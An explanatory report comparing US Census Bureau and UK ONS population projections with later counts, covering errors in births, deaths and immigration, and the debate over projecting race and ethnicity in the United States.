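For the 1974 series the Bureau assumed that women would have 2.1 children each, down from an average of 2.3 in the two middle alternatives of 1972. Its birth projections improved greatly, and from 1974 onward its projected number of births was closer than the benchmark in 11 of 16 comparisons. But when Mulder tested births per thousand people instead, the Bureau's projections were closer in only six of the 16, so their advantage over a constant assumption depends on which measure is held constant.

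The errors in the 1972 series largely cancelled out. Over twenty years its population total was the most accurate of all the series, with an average error of 0.1%, even though it projected 18% too many births, 11% too many deaths and 32% too little net immigration.

### Deaths and immigration

Every series from 1963 to 1976 projected too many deaths on average, because the Bureau underestimated how much life expectancy would improve. The 1974 series was the worst, with about 10% too many deaths over its first five years. Much of that error came from its starting assumptions, since the projection was already 8% too high in the first year. Accuracy improved in the 1980s, and the 1982 and 1986 series stayed within about 1% of actual deaths over ten years.

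Mulder's benchmark for deaths, which holds the number per thousand people constant, beat most of the Bureau's series because the actual rate changed little. An aging population raises the rate, and longer lives reduce it. From 1977 these effects roughly balanced, and the rate stayed between 8.5 and 8.8 for two decades. The benchmark would not have this advantage in a country where one effect was much stronger than the other.

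The immigration errors have a simpler cause. In nearly every series, the Bureau assumed that net immigration would stay the same every year. Actual immigration rose for more than thirty years, so the projections fell further behind the longer they ran. Seven of the 12 series were already more than 10% too low on immigration in their first year. Until the 1986 series, the Bureau's immigration assumption left out both undocumented immigrants and emigrants.

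The benchmark also holds immigration constant, but it did better than the Bureau's projections mainly because it started from a different figure. Mulder's benchmark used estimates that the Bureau had later corrected to include undocumented immigrants and emigrants. The Bureau's demographers did not have these corrected estimates when they made the projections of the 1970s. At ten years, the benchmark's error was about a quarter smaller than the Bureau's. This suggests that better data on current immigration would have removed some of the error, but most of it would have remained because immigration kept rising.

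### The 1980 census

The 1980 census showed that the 1972, 1974 and 1976 series had started from populations that were too small, by 1.4% for the 1976 series. The Bureau corrected its estimates by spreading the missing 5 million people over the decade, about half a million a year.

The correction also raised the estimates of past growth, which made the growth projections look less accurate. Mulder calculated growth-rate errors of 0.21 and 0.25 percentage points for the first five years of the 1974 and 1976 series. In 1987, John Long had calculated errors of 0.09 and 0.18 points for the first four years of the same series when he left out the correction. More than half of the apparent error in the 1974 series therefore seems to come from the estimates.

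The 1976 series was too low by an average of 4.8 million over its first five years and 6.6 million over twenty. Most of the shortfall was therefore there almost from the start, and good assumptions about births could not remove it.

The episode also weakens the case for the constant-growth benchmark. The benchmark appears to use the corrected growth rate for each base year, so its 1970s projections rely on information that nobody had at the time. A demographer who assumed constant growth in 1974 would have started from the same low estimate as the Bureau.

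### Why the series of the 1990s did better

The series with base years 1991, 1992 and 1994 were much more accurate over their first five years. Their growth-rate errors were 0.03, 0.08 and 0.04 percentage points, and all three were more accurate than assuming a constant growth rate. Projected births were within 0.5% of actual births on average in the 1991 series and within 0.9% in the 1994 series.

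The Bureau had changed its methods by then. It had better data on immigrants and had dropped an assumption that the birth rates of different racial groups would converge. In 1992 it also stopped projecting fertility by cohort and held current birth rates at each age constant, as in the constant-rate benchmark, which had long been more accurate than the Bureau's own projections. The 1994 series kept rates constant for most racial groups, but assumed falling rates for Hispanic and Asian women.

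Mulder attributes most of the improvement to more stable conditions. The birth rate had stayed between 65.2 and 70.9 per thousand since 1973, and births were steady after 1990. The 1986 series supports this explanation. It used the same kind of statistical time-series model for short-term fertility as the 1991 series, but births rose in the late 1980s and the 1986 series was 8% too low over its first five years. The model worked well in the 1991 series, when births were no longer rising.

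The good results cover only about five years, and the 1957 series also looked excellent for five years before it failed. In addition, Mulder had to compare the projections with estimates that the Bureau had not yet corrected using the 2000 census. Given what happened in 1980, the true errors may be larger than they look.

### The test against the 2020 census

The Bureau's last projection for 2020, from the 2017 series, was 332.6 million. The census counted 331.4 million, so the projection was 1.2 million, or 0.36%, too high. That is a good result, but the projection started from the 2016 population and covered only four years. Mulder found an average error of 0.97% at five years.

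The projection is for July 1 and the census for April 1, so some of the gap is not projection error. If the population was growing by about 0.5% a year, three months of growth would account for some 400,000 people, a third of the difference.

A much simpler method did just as well. *How accurate are our 50-State population projections?* describes a projection that the Cooper Center, a Virginia research group, made in 2018 by extrapolating from the 2010 census and the Bureau's 2017 estimates. Its total of 332.5 million was 0.33% too high. The two projections differ by about 110,000 people, which is too small a difference to show that either method is better. The Cooper Center concludes that simple assumptions work better than elaborate ones when the data are good. Mulder's results mostly support this for national totals a few years ahead.

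### Immigration since 2022

The 2023 series soon proved too low on immigration. In *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, estimates that net immigration was 3.5 million in 2023 and 2.3 million in 2024. It reports that these figures exceed the Bureau's high-immigration scenario by 1.9 million and 674,000, so that scenario must have assumed about 1.6 million net immigrants in each year. Since the high scenario is about 50% above the main series, the main series assumed roughly 1.1 million, or less if the 50% applies only to arrivals.

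The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration*, from January 2026, puts net migration at 2.7 million in the year to mid-2024, more than a million above the high scenario. Net migration then fell to 1.3 million in the year to mid-2025. The Bureau projects that it will fall to 321,000 in the year to mid-2026, well below the main series.

These misses have already affected the total. The main series started from 333.3 million in 2022. Even at 0.5% growth a year, it would have reached only about 338.3 million by mid-2025, whereas the Census Bureau now estimates 341.8 million. The projection was about 1% too low after three years, which is as large as the average error after five years in Mulder's study. Part of the error comes from the base population, because the Bureau has since raised its estimate for 2022. If migration stays low, the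 gap will shrink, and the total could look accurate again because earlier and later errors offset each other.

Assuming constant immigration would not have done better this time. Holding it at the 2024 level of 2.7 million would have given a figure 1.4 million too high for the following year. The main series was closer, but only because it had not included the surge in the first place. Constant rates do well when a trend has settled or when forecasters expect a recovery that never comes, but they cannot predict a turning point either.

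The Bureau found this out with its own short-term projections, which carry each set of estimates forward for monthly surveys. It used to hold migration constant at the latest year's level. In January 2026 that would have meant assuming migration of 1.3 million a year up to 2028, which the Bureau judged too high. Instead, it used recent monthly data on arrivals and assumed that emigration among migrants from Mexico and other Latin American countries would double in 2026. It then held migration at the 2026 level for the next two years.

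### How uncertain the estimates are

The figures for recent migration are uncertain. In late 2024 the Bureau raised its figures for 2022 and 2023 to include more refugees, asylum seekers and other humanitarian migrants. It made a much smaller change to its figure for the year to mid-2024, which it first estimated at 2.8 million and later revised to 2.7 million. Each annual release revises the estimates for every year back to the last census, so the measured error of a projection can change long after its publication.

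The Congressional Budget Office has also revised its figures, cutting its estimate of net immigration in 2024 by 500,000 between September 2025 and January 2026. Its estimate for the early 2020s is much higher than the Bureau's. It estimates 8.6 million net immigrants from the start of 2020 to the end of 2023, while the Bureau's 2024 release had 4.4 million from April 2020 to July 2023. The budget office's period is nine months longer, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

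Emigration is the hardest part to measure, since people who have left cannot answer an American survey. The U.S. Census Bureau looked at its monthly labor force survey, in which the foreign-born population fell by 1.4 million between January and June 2025. Many people may have left, or immigrants may have become less willing to respond. The Bureau also used a Mexican household survey that asks where people lived a year earlier. The survey showed more people moving from the United States to Mexico, including American-born children who had probably moved with their Mexican-born parents.

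Estimates for 2025 differ even on whether more people arrived or left. The budget office estimates net immigration at 410,000 for the calendar year, while economists at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute put it between −260,000 and −70,000 (Gooding 2026, *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*). The Bureau's 1.3 million is not directly comparable because its year includes the second half of 2024, when immigration was still much higher.

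The same economists expect a larger loss in 2026, with net migration of between −890,000 and −340,000, according to *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026). They assume about 500,000 more births than deaths, so the population would shrink by roughly 115,000 at the midpoint of their range and grow by 160,000 at the upper end. They attribute the change much more to a collapse in arrivals than to deportations. As recently as January, their range for 2026 had included positive net migration.

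The Bureau's next estimates, for July 1, 2026, are due on December 17, according to Newsroom America. They will replace the projected 321,000 with an estimate and revise the figures for the earlier years. The estimates stop halfway through 2026, so they will not show whether the population shrank over the calendar year.

### When deaths will exceed births

The Congressional Budget Office publishes projections more often than the Bureau does, so its projections show how expectations changed during these years. Its *The Demographic Outlook* (2024) projected that deaths would exceed births from 2040. By September 2025 the office had moved that date to 2031, two years earlier than in its previous projection, as Fortune (2025) reported, and in January 2026 it moved the date to 2030.

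| Projection published | Deaths first exceed births | Long-run total fertility rate | Net immigration, 2025 and 2026 combined | Population in the mid-2050s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2040 | 1.70 | 4.4 million | 383 million |
| January 2025 | 2033 | 1.60 | 3.6 million | 372 million |
| September 2025 | 2031 | 1.57 | about 1.0 million | 367 million |
| January 2026 | 2030 | 1.53 | 1.0 million | 364 million |

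The largest change, from 2040 to 2033, came before the new restrictions on immigration, and lower fertility probably explains most of it. In January 2024 the budget office expected the total fertility rate to rise from 1.67 to 1.70, partly because it assumed that women who had postponed having children would have them in their thirties. Instead the rate fell to 1.60 in 2024. The Bureau made a similar mistake in the 1960s, when it expected births to recover.

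Fertility and immigration both contributed to the later revisions. The budget office also changed how it estimated the fertility of immigrant women, replacing the United Nations projections it had partly relied on with American data, which gave lower rates.

The projected date when deaths begin to exceed births is sensitive to assumptions because the two numbers are already close. The Census Bureau estimates that births exceeded deaths by 519,000 in the year to mid-2025, compared with about 1.1 million in 2017. That surplus would disappear by about 2040 if it shrank by 35,000 a year, and by about 2030 if it shrank by 100,000 a year. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore move the date by years while changing the projected total population much less. The budget office's projection of the mid-2050s population fell by about 5% between January 2024 and January 2026.

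The Bureau's 2023 series still puts the crossover in 2038. It assumes slightly higher fertility than the budget office does, and a life expectancy of 80.2 years in 2026, compared with the budget office's 79.0. The Social Security trustees, whose projections determine how long the pension fund is expected to last, assume higher fertility than either. In their 2025 projections, the total fertility rate rises from 1.65 in 2026 to 1.90 in 2045.

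## Projecting race and ethnicity in the United States

The cohort-component method relies on the certainty that someone aged 30 in 2025 will be 65 in 2060 if still alive. Race cannot be projected with the same certainty, because people describe themselves differently from one census to the next, and the government changes both the list of possible answers and the rules for coding them. The balancing equation for a racial group therefore needs an extra term for people who enter or leave the group other than by birth, death or international migration. The Census Bureau's projections omit this term and treat each person as staying in the same group for life.

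The omission matters most for people of mixed descent. *The Surge of Young Americans from Minority-White Mixed Families* (Alba 2021) describes a study that matched people's answers in the 2000 and 2010 censuses. Only 6% of all people gave inconsistent answers, but of those recorded as both Asian and white in one census, barely a third gave the same answer in the other.

The official categories have changed too. The federal standard of 1977 had four races, according to the National Academies' expert review *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). The 1997 standard had five and let people choose more than one. Hispanic origin is a separate question, so Hispanic people can be of any race. In the projections, "non-Hispanic white" means people who are not Hispanic and whose only race is white. Predictions that whites will become a minority usually use this definition and count everyone else as part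 of the minority.

### How projected babies get a race

American birth records give the race and Hispanic origin of the parents but not of the child. The Bureau fills the gap with what it calls the Kid Link method, which uses the way parents described their children in the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology, Assumptions, and Inputs for the 2014 National Projections* (2014) sets out the steps:

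1. Project the number of births to mothers of each age, race and Hispanic origin.
2. Build a pool of potential fathers for mothers of each age. It consists of men whose age is within one standard deviation of the average for fathers of those mothers' children. The Bureau adjusts the racial mix of the pool, because men in some groups are likelier than others to be fathers.
3. For each combination of parents, find out how households in the 2010 census described their children aged 0 to 17, and divide the projected births in the same proportions.

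In an example with invented figures, the Bureau projects 1,000 babies of Hispanic mothers and assigns 150 of them non-Hispanic white fathers from the pool. If such couples described 80% of their children as Hispanic and 20% as non-Hispanic white in 2010, the Bureau would add 120 Hispanic babies and 30 non-Hispanic white babies to the population. None could be counted as half Hispanic, because the census classifies each person as either Hispanic or non-Hispanic.

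If 30 of the 120 Hispanic babies grew up to call themselves white and not Hispanic, a later census would count 60 non-Hispanic whites among the 150, twice as many as projected. The projected total would still be right, but the error in the breakdown would carry over to the next generation, because the Bureau assigns children a race based on their mother's group.

The proportions in the third step stay the same in every projected year, so the method assumes that couples in 2050 will describe their children's race and ethnicity as couples did in 2010. The projected racial mix of births changes only when the mix of parents changes. The Bureau says that it matches fathers to mothers by age, but does not explain how it allows for people's tendency to have children within their own racial or ethnic group. If it allows too little for this tendency, it will project too many mixed couples.

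The birth data for the 2023 series had the same gap, according to Johnson, and the Bureau probably filled it in much the same way.

### The date when non-Hispanic whites fall below half

In 2000, the U.S. Census Bureau projected that non-Hispanic whites would fall below half of the population in 2059. Its later projections moved the date to the 2040s. *Projected Race and Hispanic Origin*, a table from the 2017 series, puts the non-Hispanic white share at 51.7% in 2040 and 49.7% in 2045. If the share falls steadily between those years, 2045 is the first year below half.

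For the 2023 series, Johnson gives the share as 58.9% in 2022 and 44.9% in 2060. A straight line between these figures crosses 50% in about 2046. The same method gives a date about a year too late for the 2017 series, so the share in the 2023 series probably falls below 50% in 2045 or 2046. The last column of the table uses this method for each scenario.

| Immigration | Non-Hispanic white, 2060 | Hispanic, 2060 | Non-Hispanic whites fall below half |
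|---|---|---|---|
| High | 42.7% | 27.8% | about 2043 |
| Main series | 44.9% | 26.9% | about 2046 |
| Low | 46.6% | 26.2% | about 2050 |
| Zero | 50.7% | 24.6% | after 2060 |

More than half of the projected decline in the white share of the population would happen even without further foreign-born immigration. The share falls by 14.0 percentage points in the main series and by 8.2 points in the zero-immigration scenario. Younger Americans are already more diverse than older ones, so the white share falls as older people die, and births do not restore it. Johnson told Texas Public Radio that the Hispanic population would grow through natural increase.

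The projected white share of the population has been much more stable than the projected total population. Projected growth was much lower in the 2023 series than in the 2017 series, but the white share in 2060 rose only from 44.3% to 44.9% because the projections for the white population and the other groups fell by similar proportions.

The date is more sensitive. The white share falls by about 0.4 points a year in the 2040s, so an error of one point in the share moves the date by two or three years. A change in who counts as white can easily shift the share by that much.

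### Alba's argument about mixed families

Alba thinks the projected white minority results largely from how the Bureau classifies children of mixed families. He calculates from birth certificates that 10.8% of babies born in 2018 had one non-Hispanic white parent and one minority parent. The minority parent was Hispanic in more than half of these cases. He also reports that 19% of all births with a white parent were mixed. These figures imply that about 57% of babies had at least one white parent, but only about 46% had only white recorded parents. Whether white babies are a majority therefore depends on how mixed babies are classified, and most published figures count mixed babies as minority.

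The Cooper Center's *The Misleading Narrative of a Disappearing White Majority* makes a similar argument from the same year's births, but puts the share of babies with parents of different races or ethnicities at over 40%, compared with 14.5% in Alba's count. The Center seems to count Hispanic parents as white if they report their race as white. Alba does not, so his figures are the better guide to the non-Hispanic white share.

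Alba then asks how people from mixed families live as adults. Among American-born men aged 25 to 39, 30% of those with Hispanic and white ancestry had a college degree, compared with 37% of white men and 16% of men with only Hispanic ancestry. Most married people under 40 with both ancestries had a white spouse. People with one Black and one white parent are an exception, since they face more racism and more often have mainly Black friends.

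Alba's point about changing identities bears most directly on accuracy. In *How Census Data Mislead Us about Ethno-Racial Change in the United States*, published in New Labor Forum, he points out that parents usually report mixed backgrounds for their children, and the Bureau then projects those children and their descendants as minorities. But adults of mixed descent often report only one group, most commonly non-Hispanic white. He therefore expects future censuses to count more whites than the Bureau projects. He calls this a hypothesis, and says that the Bureau's projection of a white minority is also a hypothesis.

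The matched censuses do not show that the projections have too few whites, because people switch in both directions. Someone recorded as white in 2000 and mixed in 2010 counts as inconsistent, as does someone who did the reverse. Alba would need evidence of a net movement towards white as mixed children grow up.

By a rough calculation, whether non-Hispanic whites are a majority in 2060 could depend on how people with one white and one minority parent are classified. In the main series, non-Hispanic whites fall short of a majority that year by 5.1% of the population, or 18.6 million people. At the 2018 rate, about 410,000 babies a year would have one white and one minority parent, or 15.6 million between 2022 and 2060. Together with the mixed children and young adults already alive, they could probably fill the gap if nearly all of them counted as white, but not if only half did. The Bureau's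 method already includes some of them in the projected white population.

Alba proposes that the Bureau put them in a separate category, neither white nor minority, instead of counting them all as white. If that category held more than the same 5.1% of the population in 2060, whites would still be below half, but so would all the other minority groups combined.

### The replies to Alba

In *A Response to Richard Alba's “The Likely Persistence of a White Majority”*, published in New Labor Forum, the sociologists G. Cristina Mora and Michael Rodríguez-Muñiz argue that racial categories have always come out of politics, and they object to treating classification as a question of accuracy. The Hispanic category exists because Mexican American, Puerto Rican and other leaders demanded it in the 1970s. Before then, Hispanic people were counted in the white figures, which made it hard to prove that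 they were poorer or less educated. Mora and Rodríguez-Muñiz fear that moving some Hispanic and mixed-race people back into the white category would hide such inequalities again.

They also doubt that someone who reports being white has joined the white mainstream. They cite Julie Dowling's finding that some Mexican Americans choose "white" on the census to resist being treated as outsiders, even though others do not accept them as white. This is a good objection to treating the figures as a measure of social acceptance, but a weaker one to projecting how people will answer the census, because their motives matter less there than their answers.

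Alba replies that they misread him, since he never proposed reclassifying these people as white. He adds that a broad Hispanic category can itself hide inequality. As more of its members come from mixed and better-off families, the average becomes a poorer measure of how those who face the most discrimination are doing.

Mora and Rodríguez-Muñiz point out that projections leave out politics and also affect it, because predictions that white people will become a minority can feed a backlash against immigrants. They would rather not offer a rival forecast. Alba shares their worry about a backlash, but he thinks better classification is part of the answer.

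Starr, Prewitt and colleagues summarize four responses to Alba's original article that were published in the magazine *The American Prospect*. Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the Census Bureau, urged the Bureau to take the argument seriously because he thought the anti-immigrant movement relied on a flawed premise. William Darity, a professor of public policy, agreed that intermarriage among Hispanics was a reason for caution about a future nonwhite majority. The sociologist Frank Bean suggested that the country might never have one. Harold Meyerson, the magazine's executive editor, argued that the number of people who call themselves white matters less to the parties than how Hispanics and the children of mixed marriages vote.

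### How the 2020 census changed the coding

The 2020 census was the first large test of these expectations, but the Bureau changed both the race question and how it coded the answers. It added a space for people to write in their origins under "White" and "Black". It also recorded up to 200 characters of each answer, compared with 30 in 2010, and up to six origins instead of two.

The National Academies review explains how the classification of race changed between 2010 and 2020. A Hispanic woman who ticked only "White" in 2010 counted as white alone. If she ticked "White" in 2020 and wrote "Mexican" beneath it, the Bureau coded her as white and "some other race", and therefore counted her as multiracial. If a non-Hispanic man ticked "White" and wrote in the name of an American Indian tribe, the Bureau coded him as white and American Indian, whether or not he meant to report two races.

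The number of people counted as being of two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9% of the population) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020. The share of Hispanics counted as white alone fell from 53.0% to 20.3%. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the multiracial increase to better question design, coding and processing, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026).

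The National Academies panel concluded that nobody could know exactly how much the new coding contributed to the increase, because the Bureau had not coded a sample of answers under both sets of rules. But evidence from the American Community Survey suggests that the new coding caused most of it. In 2019, the survey's multiracial share was 3.4%, only half a point above the 2010 census figure. In 2020, when the survey adopted the new format, the share jumped to 11.5%, a larger change than births or marriages could produce in one year.

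Most of the people newly counted as multiracial were Hispanic, so their reclassification did not affect the non-Hispanic white count. But the number of non-Hispanic multiracial people also rose, from 6.0 million to 13.5 million, and many of them would probably have been counted as white alone under the old rules.

### Comparing the projections with the 2020 count

The table compares the 2017 series with the 2020 census. The counts for the two white groups come from rounded percentages in the National Academies review.

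| Group | Projected for 2020 (millions) | Counted in 2020 (millions) | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white alone | 198.5 | 191.8 | +3.5% |
| White alone, including Hispanics | 253.2 | 204.2 | +24% |
| Two or more races | 9.6 | 33.8 | −72% |

After only four years, the projection for non-Hispanic whites was 3.5% too high, although the projected total population was within 0.4% of the census count. The census found fewer whites than projected, whereas Alba's hypothesis predicts that it would find more.

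However, these numbers are not a fair basis for judging either the Bureau or Alba. Between 2010 and 2020, the number of non-Hispanic people coded as white and one other race rose by at least 6.6 million, which almost exactly matches the shortfall in whites. The projection had allowed for some of that growth, but the new coding could account for much of the error.

The last two rows are even less comparable. Before the Bureau makes its population estimates, it assigns people who reported "some other race" to specific race categories. The projections start from those estimates, whereas the census counts keep "some other race" as a category. A person coded as white and "some other race" is multiracial in the census count but would be white alone in the projections. Testing the projections properly would require coding the 2020 answers by the 2010 rules and then reassigning "some other race"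 as the Bureau does for its estimates.

The 2023 series also has this problem. Privacy rules delayed the detailed 2020 census results, so the Bureau's estimates combined the 2020 population total with racial distributions derived from the 2010 census. This is probably why the series starts with a white share of 58.9% in 2022, although the 2020 census had found a share of about 58%. The series also starts with a non-Hispanic multiracial share of only 2.4%, compared with about 4.1% in the census.

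If the Bureau had started from the census figures, the white share in 2022 would have been nearly two points lower. At the projected rate of decline, whites would fall below half of the population up to five years sooner, with no change in births, deaths or migration. The true effect would be smaller, because reassigning people counted as "some other race" would return some of them to the white group.

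### The federal race standard and the 2030 census

The Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), the current federal standard, should have brought the next change in categories. It combines the separate race and ethnicity questions into one, which lists "Hispanic or Latino" alongside the races, and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category. The new category would reduce the white count again, because the older standard classifies people of Middle Eastern origin as white. But the combined question would let people report being both Hispanic and white, which would make Alba's mixed group easier to see.

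The standard remains formally in force, but agencies have been slow to adopt it. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the standard was still in effect and postponed its deadlines. Michigan Public (2025) reported that an official at the office said this gave agencies more time "while we review". In March 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans, but did not change the other deadlines. The office did not announce a result of the review in that notice.

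The Census Bureau had planned to use the combined question in the American Community Survey starting in 2027. Its May 2026 notice omitted the plan without explanation, according to The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the survey will not adopt the new standard in 2027.

In September 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that a count for dividing seats in Congress should be "colorblind". Contreras reports that the Bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond. The Bureau would still ask about race in the American Community Survey and could take information from government records, but it has not explained how it would produce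 detailed counts by race.

The proposal attracted nearly 150,000 comments, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). An outside analysis of about 52,000 of them found that 86% opposed the proposal. People who comment on a rule are not a representative sample, so the figure shows little about public opinion.

The loss would be serious for projections because the 2030 census would no longer provide a new starting population with self-reported race, or a count for checking the 2017 and 2023 series. The survey could not fully replace it, because the Bureau scales the survey's results to match its population estimates, and the racial detail in those estimates has come from the census. Errors in the old racial distribution could persist in both the estimates and the survey.

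The Bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and the exact questions a year later, according to Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal.

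## The United Kingdom: fifty years of projections compared with what happened

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) projects the populations of England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland separately, by age and sex, and adds the results together. It names each series after its base year, so the 2022-based projections start from the population in mid-2022. The largest errors in American projections came from births. British projections have also overestimated births, but their totals have usually been too low, mainly because statisticians underestimated immigration.

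### How the ONS sets its assumptions

The ONS normally issues new projections every two years. It consults separate panels of academic experts on fertility, mortality and migration, first by questionnaire and then at a meeting. The experts advise, but a committee of the ONS and the statistical agencies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland makes the final decision (ONS, 2026).

The committee agrees one total fertility rate for five years ahead and another for 25 years ahead. In the 2024-based projections, these are 1.38 in 2029 and 1.42 in 2049, compared with an actual rate of 1.40 in 2024. The ONS had drawn targets of 1.38 and 1.40 from its experts' answers, so the committee's long-term rate is slightly higher than the experts' figure. The long-term rate is based on the assumption that women under 30 will have fewer children than they do now and women over 30 will have more.

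For mortality, the ONS projects how fast death rates will fall. It fits a statistical model to deaths from 1975 to 2024 to estimate how fast death rates are now falling at each age. The model separates the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, because death rates have fallen faster for some generations than for others. The ONS then assumes that these rates of decline will change gradually until they reach 1.1% a year in 2049 for everyone up to age 90. At that pace, a death rate falls by about 24% in 25 years.

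The ONS uses its simplest method for migration. It holds the figure constant after the first few years because it has no data showing whether migration will rise or fall. The 2024-based series starts with the ONS's provisional estimate of 204,000 net migrants in the year to mid-2025 (ONS, 2026). For the following year, the ONS projects 138,000, using "stay rates" (the shares of people on each type of visa who remain in the country after a given time) to work out how many recent arrivals will leave. From the year to mid-2027 onward, it assumes 230,000 a year.

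The experts' average answers were 188,000 for 2027, 186,000 for 2030 and 244,000 for 2050. The highest and lowest answers for 2027 were 465,000 apart, twice the figure the ONS adopted.

The assumption of 230,000 also depends heavily on the ONS's decision to leave the three years to mid-2024 out of its ten-year average. Net migration peaked at about 924,000 in the year to mid-2023. Replacing an average year in the calculation with that one would have raised the assumption to about 300,000.

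### Average errors since 1971

The ONS (2025) compared its main projection series from 1971 onward with later estimates. The table gives the average errors for the United Kingdom. A negative figure means the projections were too low.

| Component | Years ahead | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 14 | just over −1% |
| Total fertility rate | 15 | +0.2 children per woman |
| Births | 10 | +8.1% |
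| Births | 21 | +3.9% |
| Deaths | 10 | +2.5% |
| Life expectancy at birth, women | 20 | −1.5 years |
| Life expectancy at birth, men | 20 | −2.5 years |
| Net international migration | 5 | −75,476 people a year |

These averages keep the signs of the errors, so they are not comparable with Mulder's mean absolute errors for the United States.

In June 2025 the ONS announced that the data in its comparison for the 2012-, 2014-, 2016- and 2018-based projections were a year out, so that the projected population for 2021, for example, appeared under 2022. In March 2026 it corrected this and other mistakes and recalculated the average errors, but the projections themselves did not change.

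Even in the corrected version, the ONS's statement that all the projections for mid-2022 were too low looks wrong. It is true of some older ones. The 1983-based series gave 58.6 million, 9.0 million (13%) below the estimate of 67.6 million. But the 2014-based series started from 64.6 million and reached 69.0 million in 2024 (ONS, 2015). At a steady pace, it would have reached about 68.1 million in 2022, half a million too high. An ONS review of its local projections for England also found that the 2021 population was lower than in all four series with base years from 2012 to 2018. The statement may be left over from the misdated figures, which would have hidden most of the excess.

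By 2024, after two years of record immigration, the ONS's 2014-based projection was about 0.3 million too low, although in 2022 it had looked too high. The estimates could change again, since the ONS still regularly revises its figures for mid-2022 onward, as it explains in *Population estimates for the UK, England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland*.

The UK average mostly reflects England, where the shortfall was largest. Statisticians overestimated growth in Scotland between 1980 and 2005, when its population was falling, and several times projected larger increases for Wales than occurred.

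### Births and deaths that cancelled out

The population totals have been more accurate than the births and migration behind them because some errors offset others. The ONS now projects about 640,000 births and 685,000 deaths a year over the next decade. With average ten-year errors, those projections would include about 52,000 too many births and 17,000 too many deaths a year. If they also included 75,000 too few migrants, projected annual growth would be only about 40,000 too low. The calculation is rough because the migration error is for five years ahead and gets larger after that.

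The 1975-based projections are an extreme case. By 2013 they had overestimated births by 3 million and deaths by almost 3 million, so the two errors had little effect on the projected total population.

They did affect its age structure. The 3 million surplus babies would all have been under 40 in 2013, whereas most of the people whom the statisticians wrongly expected to die were old. The 1975-based series had 2.6 million too few people aged 60 and over in 2011, according to *The evolution of population projections since 1955* by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the government's official economic forecasts. Anyone who used that series to plan pensions would have made a serious mistake.

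The two errors also had separate causes, so nobody could have relied on them to cancel. The statisticians of the 1970s expected fertility to recover from its fall, and they underestimated how much longer people would live. For the 1965-based series, statisticians assumed that the high fertility of the early 1960s would continue. Nothing offset that error in births, and 25 years later the series was 9.5 million too high. The 1955-based series, made before the 1960s baby boom, was almost 3 million too low after 25 years.

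### Migration and the enlargement of the European Union

Since the 1970s, migration has been the largest source of error in most of the projections. In that decade, official statisticians assumed that more people would leave Britain than arrive. Net migration has been positive every year since the early 1990s, but the 1996-based series was the first to assume a long-term net inflow. Even after that, the statisticians usually assumed that net migration would stay flat, but it rose. The OBR compared several series with the country's actual annual growth up to 2011, and each was wrong by more than 100,000 people a year.

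The 2004-based projections show why the migration assumption was so often late. Ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, and migration from them to Britain then increased sharply. The projections included none of this increase, although the enlargement was expected. The ONS explains that it can base an assumption on a new trend only after the trend has appeared in the data for several years.

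The same delay can make a projection too high when migration falls. For the 2022-based projections, the ONS used a ten-year average of net migration that ended at the peak, in mid-2023. This raised its long-term assumption from 315,000 to 340,000 a year, as the BBC's *Net migration could push UK population to 72.5m* reported in January 2025. Net migration was already falling, and within months James Robards, head of the ONS's projections team, told LBC radio that "in the short term our national projections were running too high".

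That January, the Social Market Foundation had criticized the 340,000 assumption on different grounds, arguing that it amounted to a political forecast that governments would fail to reduce migration for decades. The criticism was reasonable, since the ONS cut the figure by a third fifteen months later, but a lower constant figure is also a guess about politics because migration depends on what governments do.

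The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of population estimates and projections* (2021) judged the national methods fit for purpose but found that the cohort-component method does not cope well with shocks such as Brexit and the pandemic. It also asked the ONS for clearer guidance on the "shelf-life" of projections, so that users would know how far ahead they could rely on them.

### The base error of 2010

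Most of the error in the 2010-based projections came from the starting population. The ONS updates its population estimates each year between censuses, and errors accumulate until the next count. The 2010-based series started nine years after the 2001 census and one year before the next. The 2011 census led the ONS to raise its estimates, which showed that the series had started too low. The US Census Bureau's projections had the same problem before the 1980 census. This is a reason to trust a series made just after a census more than one made just before.

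### Life expectancy after 2010

For decades, statisticians underestimated how long people would live. Life expectancy began rising more slowly around 2010, and projections made since then have overestimated it and so underestimated the number of deaths.

The average errors of 1.5 years for women and 2.5 years for men do not reflect this reversal, because they are for projections twenty years ahead and so cover only those made by about 2002. Raising today's ONS projections by those amounts would probably make them less accurate.

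A baby boy in England had a life expectancy of 79.3 years in both 2012 and 2023, according to the Social Market Foundation. In 2012 the ONS expected life expectancy to rise by an average of 0.18 years annually up to 2047, which would have added about two years by 2023. The Foundation thinks the ONS would do better to assume no further improvement. That assumption would have been exactly right for English boys over those eleven years, which included the pandemic, but badly wrong in the previous decades.

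The ONS has made a smaller adjustment, cutting the assumed long-term improvement in death rates from 1.2% to 1.1% a year in its 2022-based projections. It did so because actual improvement had been below 1.2% for more than ten years, according to *2022-based population projections*, a bulletin from the Government Actuary's Department. It kept 1.1% in the 2024-based projections because it did not find its experts' evidence strong enough to justify a change. Men's projected life expectancy therefore rises from 79.4 years in 2024 to 82.4 in 2049, or 0.12 years annually.

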